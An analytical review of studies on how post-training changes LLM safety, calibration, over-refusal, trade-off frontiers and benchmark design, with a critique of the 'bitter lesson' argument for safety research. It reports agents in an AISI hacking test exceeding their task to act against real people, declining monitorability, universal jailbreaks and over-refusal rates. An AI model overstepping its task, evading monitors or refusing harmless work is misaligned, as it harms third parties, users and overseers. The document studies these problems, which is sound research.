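*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured five properties of Llama-7B and three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) before and after training on human preferences. The training data came from Anthropic's HH dataset, which pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred replies (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from the pairs, either through a separate reward model (PPO) or directly (DPO).

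| Property | What the test measures | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Failure to recognise wrong actions | Down 31% |
| Toxicity | Offensive continuations of a sentence | Negligible |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down 25% |
| Privacy | Disclosure of details the model should keep private | Up 12% |

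If the training simply made models more inclined to say yes, that could explain both the gain in moral judgement and the increase in bias. Every action in the ethics test was wrong, so the right answer to "Is this action morally wrong?" was always yes. In the bias test, yes was always the biased answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more inclined to agree with users, but they use this to explain only the increase in bias.

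The other losses also seem to depend on what the data rewarded. Privacy leaks rose mainly in the second stage, perhaps because the comparisons taught models to comply with the user's latest request. Truthfulness fell mostly during supervised fine-tuning. By contrast, training on the Tülu 3 preference data, which included ratings for truthfulness, raised it, so preference training doesn't always have the same effect.

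### Calibration before and after post-training

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered without written-out reasoning were well calibrated, and their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy. So in that setting, capability doesn't confound links between calibration and other properties.

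They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version with supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, like the base model, but the one that also had DPO was badly miscalibrated. They attribute this to the training objectives. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both reward a model for assigning accurate probabilities to text, so if a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss. DPO's objective doesn't reward accurate probabilities in this way.

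Some studies find that post-training harms calibration, but *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size, and that their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. The effect probably depends on the training and on how researchers measure confidence.

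Even where post-training harms calibration, much of the damage seems avoidable. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to correct that of a post-trained one, without access to the right answers. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, this cut calibration error on medical questions from 25.2% to 5.4%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of the problem to how models assess their own answers, and also offers a remedy that needs no retraining. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) blames incentives, since most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, and developers who train for high scores therefore end up rewarding confident guesses.

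Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a different incentive. They trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with two kinds of reinforcement learning. The ordinary kind gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also made the model state its confidence $q$ and used the reward

$$a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the model does best by stating $q = p$, and its expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model has no reason to give up accuracy for the sake of calibration.

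A logarithmic penalty could instead have created a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model stated its confidence correctly. A wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to be wrong on purpose.

The table shows results on HotpotQA, the question-answering dataset used in training, and on six other datasets.

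| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers on both sets, as it would if the model claimed certainty every time. The model's calibration improved on HotpotQA only because it got more answers right, as happened with Shen's small models. The calibration reward led to much lower calibration error at almost the same accuracy, and the model's confidence also became more informative about which answers were wrong.

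This worked better in some cases than in others. When Damani and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the best-calibrated one had first gone through a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and it lost considerable accuracy on other subjects.

### The cost of safety training to reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. The examples in one dataset had short, fixed reasoning before the refusal, while those in the other, taken from an existing collection called SafeChain, had long reasoning. The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter model, with reasoning accuracy averaged over two mathematics tests and one science test.

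| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable. The results don't establish this, because the loss in reasoning ability differed so much between the two datasets. Training on the short refusals left the model worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. It may have taught the model to think briefly about everything, which is different from teaching it to decline dangerous requests.

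Some of the loss in reasoning ability came with no gain in safety, so it wasn't a trade-off. Training another model, LIMO32B, on the long refusals lowered its science accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The main comparison also lacks a version fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless text, so fine-tuning itself could account for part of the loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, so the tax includes any loss caused by fine-tuning itself.

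Other work points to less demanding methods, such as training on 50 examples of safe reasoning, as in Yong and Bach's experiment. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several other remedies, including one that keeps the parameters most important for reasoning frozen during safety training.

### Movement along a frontier

The frontier for two properties is the set of best combinations that a given model and training method can reach, such as the highest helpfulness possible at each level of safety. Making a model more cautious may only move it along this frontier, so that it becomes safer but less helpful. A better training method shifts the frontier, so that the model can improve on one property without getting worse on the other.

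*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that safety fine-tuning can block more than 95% of unsafe requests but also makes models decline harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on about 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 600 harmful ones, and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates. The conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is therefore visible across models as well, much as it was in the factor analysis of refusal benchmarks.

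Cui and colleagues also instructed four of the models to be both helpful and safe. This left the models' weights unchanged, but all four refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose from 62% to roughly 97% on harmful requests and from 12.7% to roughly 68% on harmless ones.

A simple model can show whether this was a movement or a shift. Suppose a language model refuses any request that seems more dangerous than some threshold, and that apparent danger has a normal distribution with the same spread for harmful and harmless requests. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

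$$d = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of harmful requests refused}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of harmless requests refused})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. Lowering the threshold raises both refusal rates and leaves $d$ the same, while a model that gets better at telling the two kinds apart has a larger $d$.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, $d$ was 1.45 without the instruction and about 1.42 with it. The instruction seems to have made the model more cautious without making it any better at recognising harm. The estimate is rough because $d$ is sensitive to small errors in refusal rates near 100%. If the model had refused 95% of the harmful requests with the instruction, instead of 97%, $d$ would have been 1.19. In contrast, the GPT-4 models showed a shift, refusing many more harmful requests than this version of GPT-3.5 and about as few harmless ones.

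Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, traced a trade-off curve between truthfulness and refusal within Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained a small set of added weights to make the model give false answers, then applied the change in reverse to make it more truthful. Increasing the strength of the reversed change moved the model along the curve.

| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful requests from AdvBench that got an unsafe answer |
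|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

The first small gain in truthfulness barely weakened the model's refusals, but a gain of about six points made it answer more than a quarter of the harmful requests, so the trade-off was not linear. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the conflict to some of the model's attention heads (components that pass information between words), which contributed to both false answers and refusals. Weakening these heads to reduce false answers therefore weakened refusals too.

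### Telling a shift from a movement

A method that improves one property without worsening the other has improved the model without a trade-off between them. If one property rises and the other falls, a single comparison before and after training can't show whether the method improved the trade-off or only moved the model along it. Researchers then need to trace a trade-off curve for each method, for instance by varying the weight on safety during training, and compare the curves at equal safety.

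*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) traces such curves for a Qwen model by measuring it at six points during training. The curves compare how much training suppressed the value of power with how much it disrupted the model's other values. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO produced different curves, so the disruption that accompanied the same amount of suppression depended on the method.

In *BSO* (2026), several older methods made models safer but somewhat less helpful, while the paper's new training objective improved both safety and helpfulness on each of the two base models. The new objective still involved a trade-off, because too small a penalty for unsafe answers left the model unsafe and too large a penalty made it less helpful.

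Changing which parts of the model the training affects is sometimes enough to reduce the trade-off. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) selects attention heads for safety training by how much they matter for general ability and how strongly safety and general ability conflict in them. Training the riskiest heads left a Mistral model with 27.8% on MMLU, little better than guessing among four options. Removing the conflicting part of each update raised the score to 51.4%, and doing the same while training safer heads gave 53.5%. The method had the best balance of safety and general ability on every model tested.

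Mahmoud and colleagues used a similar idea to protect refusal. They identified directions in the model's activations linked to refusal and removed the part of each training update that lay along them. In symbols, they replaced the update $g$ with

$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_{\text{refusal}}(g)$$

where $\Pi_{\text{refusal}}(g)$ is the part of $g$ that lies in the refusal directions. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on common-sense questions. Average accuracy on seven ordinary tasks rose from 67.2% to 75.1%, and one TruthfulQA score rose from 34.8% to 36.5%. The rate of unsafe answers on AdvBench stayed below 1%, compared with 2.9% after similar fine-tuning without the protection.

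Both properties improved, but the gain in truthfulness was small. The experiment shows that a model can learn common-sense tasks without losing its refusals. It doesn't show that the much larger gains in truthfulness from the steering experiment could be achieved without the tradeoff that came with them.

### A better choice than answering or refusing

The best-controlled example of a joint gain in helpfulness and safety comes from OpenAI. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data. One version learned when to refuse, while the other learned to give the most helpful answer that stayed within the safety rules. The second version's reward was helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1.

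A question about igniting fireworks could get three kinds of answer, scored here with invented numbers. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. General safety advice with a pointer to professional standards might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.5. The third answer earns the highest reward, but a model that can only answer fully or refuse has to trade helpfulness against safety.

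Human reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety rules. They judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse, and clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and the other in 30%, and the rest were ties. Because helpfulness rose a lot and safety didn't fall, this looks like a shift of the frontier between the two.

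Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results, except that the new version was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think these failures were less severe. The automated helpfulness scores are harder to interpret than the reviewers' direct comparisons, because the scores cover only safe answers and each version gave safe answers to a somewhat different set of prompts.

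### Whether more capable models have a better frontier

In the invented example at the start, the larger models had a better frontier, since even their worse scores beat the smaller models' best ones. OpenAI's released models appear to follow a similar pattern. Reviewers judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% for o3, and preferred GPT-5 for helpfulness in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the new kind of answer especially well. But the two models also had different safety training, so capability can't explain the whole difference.

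Size alone doesn't guarantee a better balance. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model refused 31.0% of the harmless requests, while the 70-billion-parameter model refused only 3.0%. Among Qwen1.5 models, the rate rose from 39.2% with 7 billion parameters to 46.9% with 72 billion. Judging the balance also requires the refusal rates for harmful requests, because a model can refuse fewer harmless requests by becoming less cautious.

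Even a much better frontier can leave some conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness can require a loss of ordinary accuracy in image classifiers. The language-model experiments don't establish a similar limit, because their frontiers show only the best results reached so far with the methods tried. But some requests do force a choice. A licensed pyrotechnician and someone planning an attack could send the same question about ignition currents, and GPT-5 declined to give the numbers when Yuan and colleagues asked. If nothing in the conversation distinguishes the two people, even a more capable model can't help one and refuse the other.

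## What the role of capability implies for research priorities

If models will become more truthful anyway as they become more capable, safety researchers may do more good by working on something else. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* makes this argument. Its title refers to computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that AI methods designed for a fixed amount of computing power tend to lose out to methods that can use more. Ren and colleagues apply this lesson to safety and advise researchers to concentrate on flaws that will remain in future models.

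### The argument and its aim

The argument has four premises:

1. Models will keep becoming more capable, whatever safety researchers do.
2. If a safety property rises with capability across today's models, it will keep rising in future ones.
3. The benchmark that shows this rise measures the property well.
4. Safety research has limited money, people and computing power, so work on a problem that is going away takes resources from problems that aren't.

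Safety researchers should therefore work on properties that correlate weakly or negatively with capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* recommends leaving the others to capabilities researchers. It adds that resources for safety research could become severely limited if AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up, because safety might then get only a small share of the computing power.

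The aim is differential progress, which means gains in safety beyond those that capability brings. If safety scores usually rise by $b$ points for each unit of capability, the differential part of a gain is

$$\Delta S - b\,\Delta C$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in the safety score and $\Delta C$ is the change in capability. Suppose a new model is 10 points more truthful and 2 units more capable than the last one, and each unit usually brings 4 points. Capability then accounts for 8 of the 10 points, and only 2 are differential progress. This is the same kind of adjustment as effective robustness, and it has the same weakness: if past models also had safety training, $b$ includes some of its effect.

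Ren and colleagues would also count it as a success if a new technique made a safety property rise with capability. Once developers had widely adopted such a technique, researchers could move on to another problem.

A more capable model is not necessarily safer overall, since it may tell fewer falsehoods but also be more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

Few people would dispute that models will keep improving for now or that resources are limited, but the premises about correlation and measurement are easier to challenge.

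### Whether past correlations will continue

The correlations may partly reflect how developers have built models so far, as a commenter on the post objected. A co-author replied that the team does not claim the correlations will hold for more capable models or for models with new safety techniques.

Wang and colleagues provide a small test of how stable such correlations are. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 after they expanded the group to 41. Both values are below 0.40, which Ren and colleagues treat as low, so the advice to work on jailbreaks would have stayed the same. But the confidence interval for the 0.34 correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.60, so the true value could be well above 0.40.

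The choice of metric can matter more than the choice of models. On the agent benchmark R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between MMLU accuracy and the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe. The correlation was 0.71 when they averaged that share with the share of unsafe records the model caught. By the bitter lesson argument, R-Judge would be a good research target with the first metric and a poor one with the second.

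The advice about safety properties also relies on evidence from benchmarks, which may not measure those properties consistently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. So even if scores on one bias benchmark improve with capability, bias in general may not be decreasing.

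### Why a property rises with capability

Some safety properties may improve with scale only because safety researchers developed the methods that improve them. For example, larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted attacks better than smaller ones, which Howe and colleagues attribute to safety training. If researchers had decided years earlier that refusal would improve without their work, this trend might not exist.

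The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Newer models are also more capable, so a graph would show resistance to jailbreaks rising with capability. But the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system, and protection varied between companies, which suggests that the companies' own work on safeguards matters a great deal. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, similarly concludes that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

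The post partly anticipates this objection. An earlier draft put more emphasis on "model classes", groups of models built with the same mix of techniques. The researchers expected learning from human preferences to tie truthfulness and low toxicity more closely to capability. They found different correlations for base and chat models, but the differences were smaller and less consistent than expected. They recommend checking the correlations again whenever developers adopt new training techniques.

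This answer works well where developers can apply the technique without further research. It works less well for jailbreaks, because attackers keep changing their methods. If researchers stopped working on jailbreaks because robustness was rising with capability, that rise might end.

### Improvement that comes too late

Even if a property improves with scale, a correlation doesn't show how soon it will be good enough. Suppose a medical assistant gives a dangerous answer to 8% of questions, and each new generation of models halves that rate. A hospital that can accept 1% would have to wait three generations, and using the assistant now would put its current patients at risk.

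Ren and colleagues acknowledge that current models may struggle with a problem that later ones will solve, but don't discuss what people who use the current models should do. The most natural defence is that capabilities researchers and product teams will handle these problems because customers want accurate answers. That is plausible for medical errors, which customers notice and complain about, but less plausible for harms to other people, such as the victims of a fraud that a model helped plan.

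Waiting for greater capability to improve truthfulness also has a drawback, because greater capability brings new risks. If dangerous abilities arrive before a safety property is good enough, improvement a year later won't help much.

### Rare and severe failures

Average scores can improve while the worst failures remain. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000. A benchmark with 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 100 such failures in that time. Even a perfect result on 1,000 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%.

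The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, had a serious failure of this kind in its own work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which agents had internet access. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, though an average over all the runs could have looked reassuring. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened its controls.

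Few benchmarks take severity into account. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate for each kind of request by how common that request is in real use. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, this gives about 9 failures per 1,000 queries for sexual content and about 1 per 100,000 for self-harm. (Their paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match their formula.) Failures on sexual content are about 800 times as common, but a bad answer about self-harm could lead to someone's death. Setting priorities therefore requires some measure of severity as well as frequency.

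Ren and colleagues respond to the objection that dangerous edge cases will persist as models improve. They argue that, if so, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture these cases and researchers need better ones. This seems right, but it limits what a funder can conclude from the correlations. A high correlation between an ordinary benchmark and general capability is a reason to stop trying to raise that benchmark's average score, but not a reason to think that the rare failures are disappearing too.

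### Oversight is getting harder

The bitter lesson argument is most useful for identifying problems that persist or worsen as capability increases. A current example is monitorability, or how well a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

In May 2026, AISI warned that oversight was likely to become harder without effective intervention. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in AISI's tests of leading models. By December, many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning,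 which leaves a monitor with less to read.

In this case, capability is a plausible cause, since a model that can work out more of a problem internally needs to write down fewer steps. But newer models also differ in how developers trained them, so the trend alone doesn't prove that capability is responsible. Either way, we shouldn't expect the next generation of models to be easier to monitor by default, and research on monitoring would count as differential progress if it succeeded.

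### One grant under four causal pictures

Applicants might ask a funder who wants to improve alignment to support work on truthfulness, because more truthful models also tend to be better aligned. Even if the work made models more truthful, whether it also improved alignment would depend on why the two are correlated.

If capability is a common cause of truthfulness and alignment, the grant won't affect alignment. The funder should judge it as truthfulness work and ask how soon more capable models would have made the same 5-point gain without it. If that would have taken a year, the grant makes more truthful models available a year earlier. That could greatly benefit people who rely on those models for medical advice, but it doesn't justify spending an alignment budget.

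If capability is a mediator, the truthfulness work makes models more capable, which then improves alignment. The benefit is real, but other ways of raising capability would also produce it, and developers already spend heavily on those. The grant would also add to the risks that come with capability. An alignment funder should therefore be reluctant to fund the work unless it is unusually cheap.

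If truthfulness directly improves alignment, the case for the grant is much stronger, and a high correlation between truthfulness and capability doesn't refute it. A funder who applied the bitter lesson as a simple rule would reject truthfulness work because of that correlation and miss the benefit to alignment. But if greater capability will raise truthfulness anyway, some of that benefit will come without the grant. The funder still needs to ask whether the grant would add to the benefit or only bring it about sooner.

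If truthfulness and alignment are correlated because developers who work on truthfulness also tend to work on alignment, copying only the truthfulness part of their training recipe won't improve alignment. A funder would do better to find out which part does and pay for that. For example, a grant could fund safety ratings for preference data like Tülu 3's, which had none.

The funder will rarely know which picture is right but can still estimate the grant's value. The probabilities and gains below are invented.

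| Causal picture | Probability | Gain in alignment | Gain in alignment at equal capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability is a common cause | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Capability is a mediator | 15% | 2 points | 0 |
| Truthfulness directly improves alignment | 15% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Shared training recipe | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected gain | | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

If a project aimed directly at alignment would produce a gain of 1 point for the same money, that project is the better choice. On the stricter measure, the truthfulness grant would be better only if the probability of a direct effect were above 50%.

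A pilot could change the funder's decision by training copies of one model to be more truthful, then measuring their alignment and capability. If the pilot always correctly predicted whether truthfulness work would help, the funder could back that work when it would (a 15% chance of gaining 2 points) and the direct project otherwise (an 85% chance of gaining 1 point). The expected gain would rise from 1 point to 1.15, so the pilot would be worth running if it cost less than about 13% of the budget. It should also measure refusal of harmful requests, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that making a model more truthful could weaken its refusals.

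### What benchmark creators and developers report

Funders could apply the bitter lesson argument more easily if every safety benchmark reported how strongly its scores correlate with general capabilities, as Ren and colleagues recommended in 2024. Some later benchmarks report something similar. MASK compares honesty with training compute, and XL-SafetyBench compares both its safety scores with MMLU accuracy. These examples don't show how common the practice is.

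Controlling for general capability is not one of the ten recommendations that Yu and colleagues make. Their review focuses more on whether benchmarks reflect the risks of real use. They found that 81% of the benchmarks tested only for known risks, 89% used fixed test data, and 68% relied on single exchanges rather than longer conversations. Only 34% listed the risks they left out. Fixed questions about known problems are also the easiest for developers to train for, which makes it harder to tell whether a rising score reflects safer behaviour.

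Developers publish separate safety results for their models, but these may still reflect general capability. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Google DeepMind's use of BBQ for its Gemma models was therefore not unusual.

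Public leaderboards vary in how well they separate the two. Scale AI's MASK leaderboard ranks models by honesty, which its creators designed to be distinct from accuracy. R-Judge's main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe scores

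$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. F1 also correlated at 0.76 with MMLU accuracy. A high F1 score could therefore come from general capability or from labelling nearly everything unsafe. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the full counts of right and wrong verdicts, and stating what each safety score measures, how it is calculated and which models it covers.

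Better reporting goes against strong incentives. Ren and colleagues describe three ways that safetywashing arises. People tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Companies under public pressure can present capability gains as evidence of responsibility. Researchers who need funding have a reason to describe capability work in terms of safety. Funders can weaken the funding incentive by asking applicants for the capabilities correlation of any benchmark they plan to improve, and how much they expect scores to improve if the model's capability stays the same.
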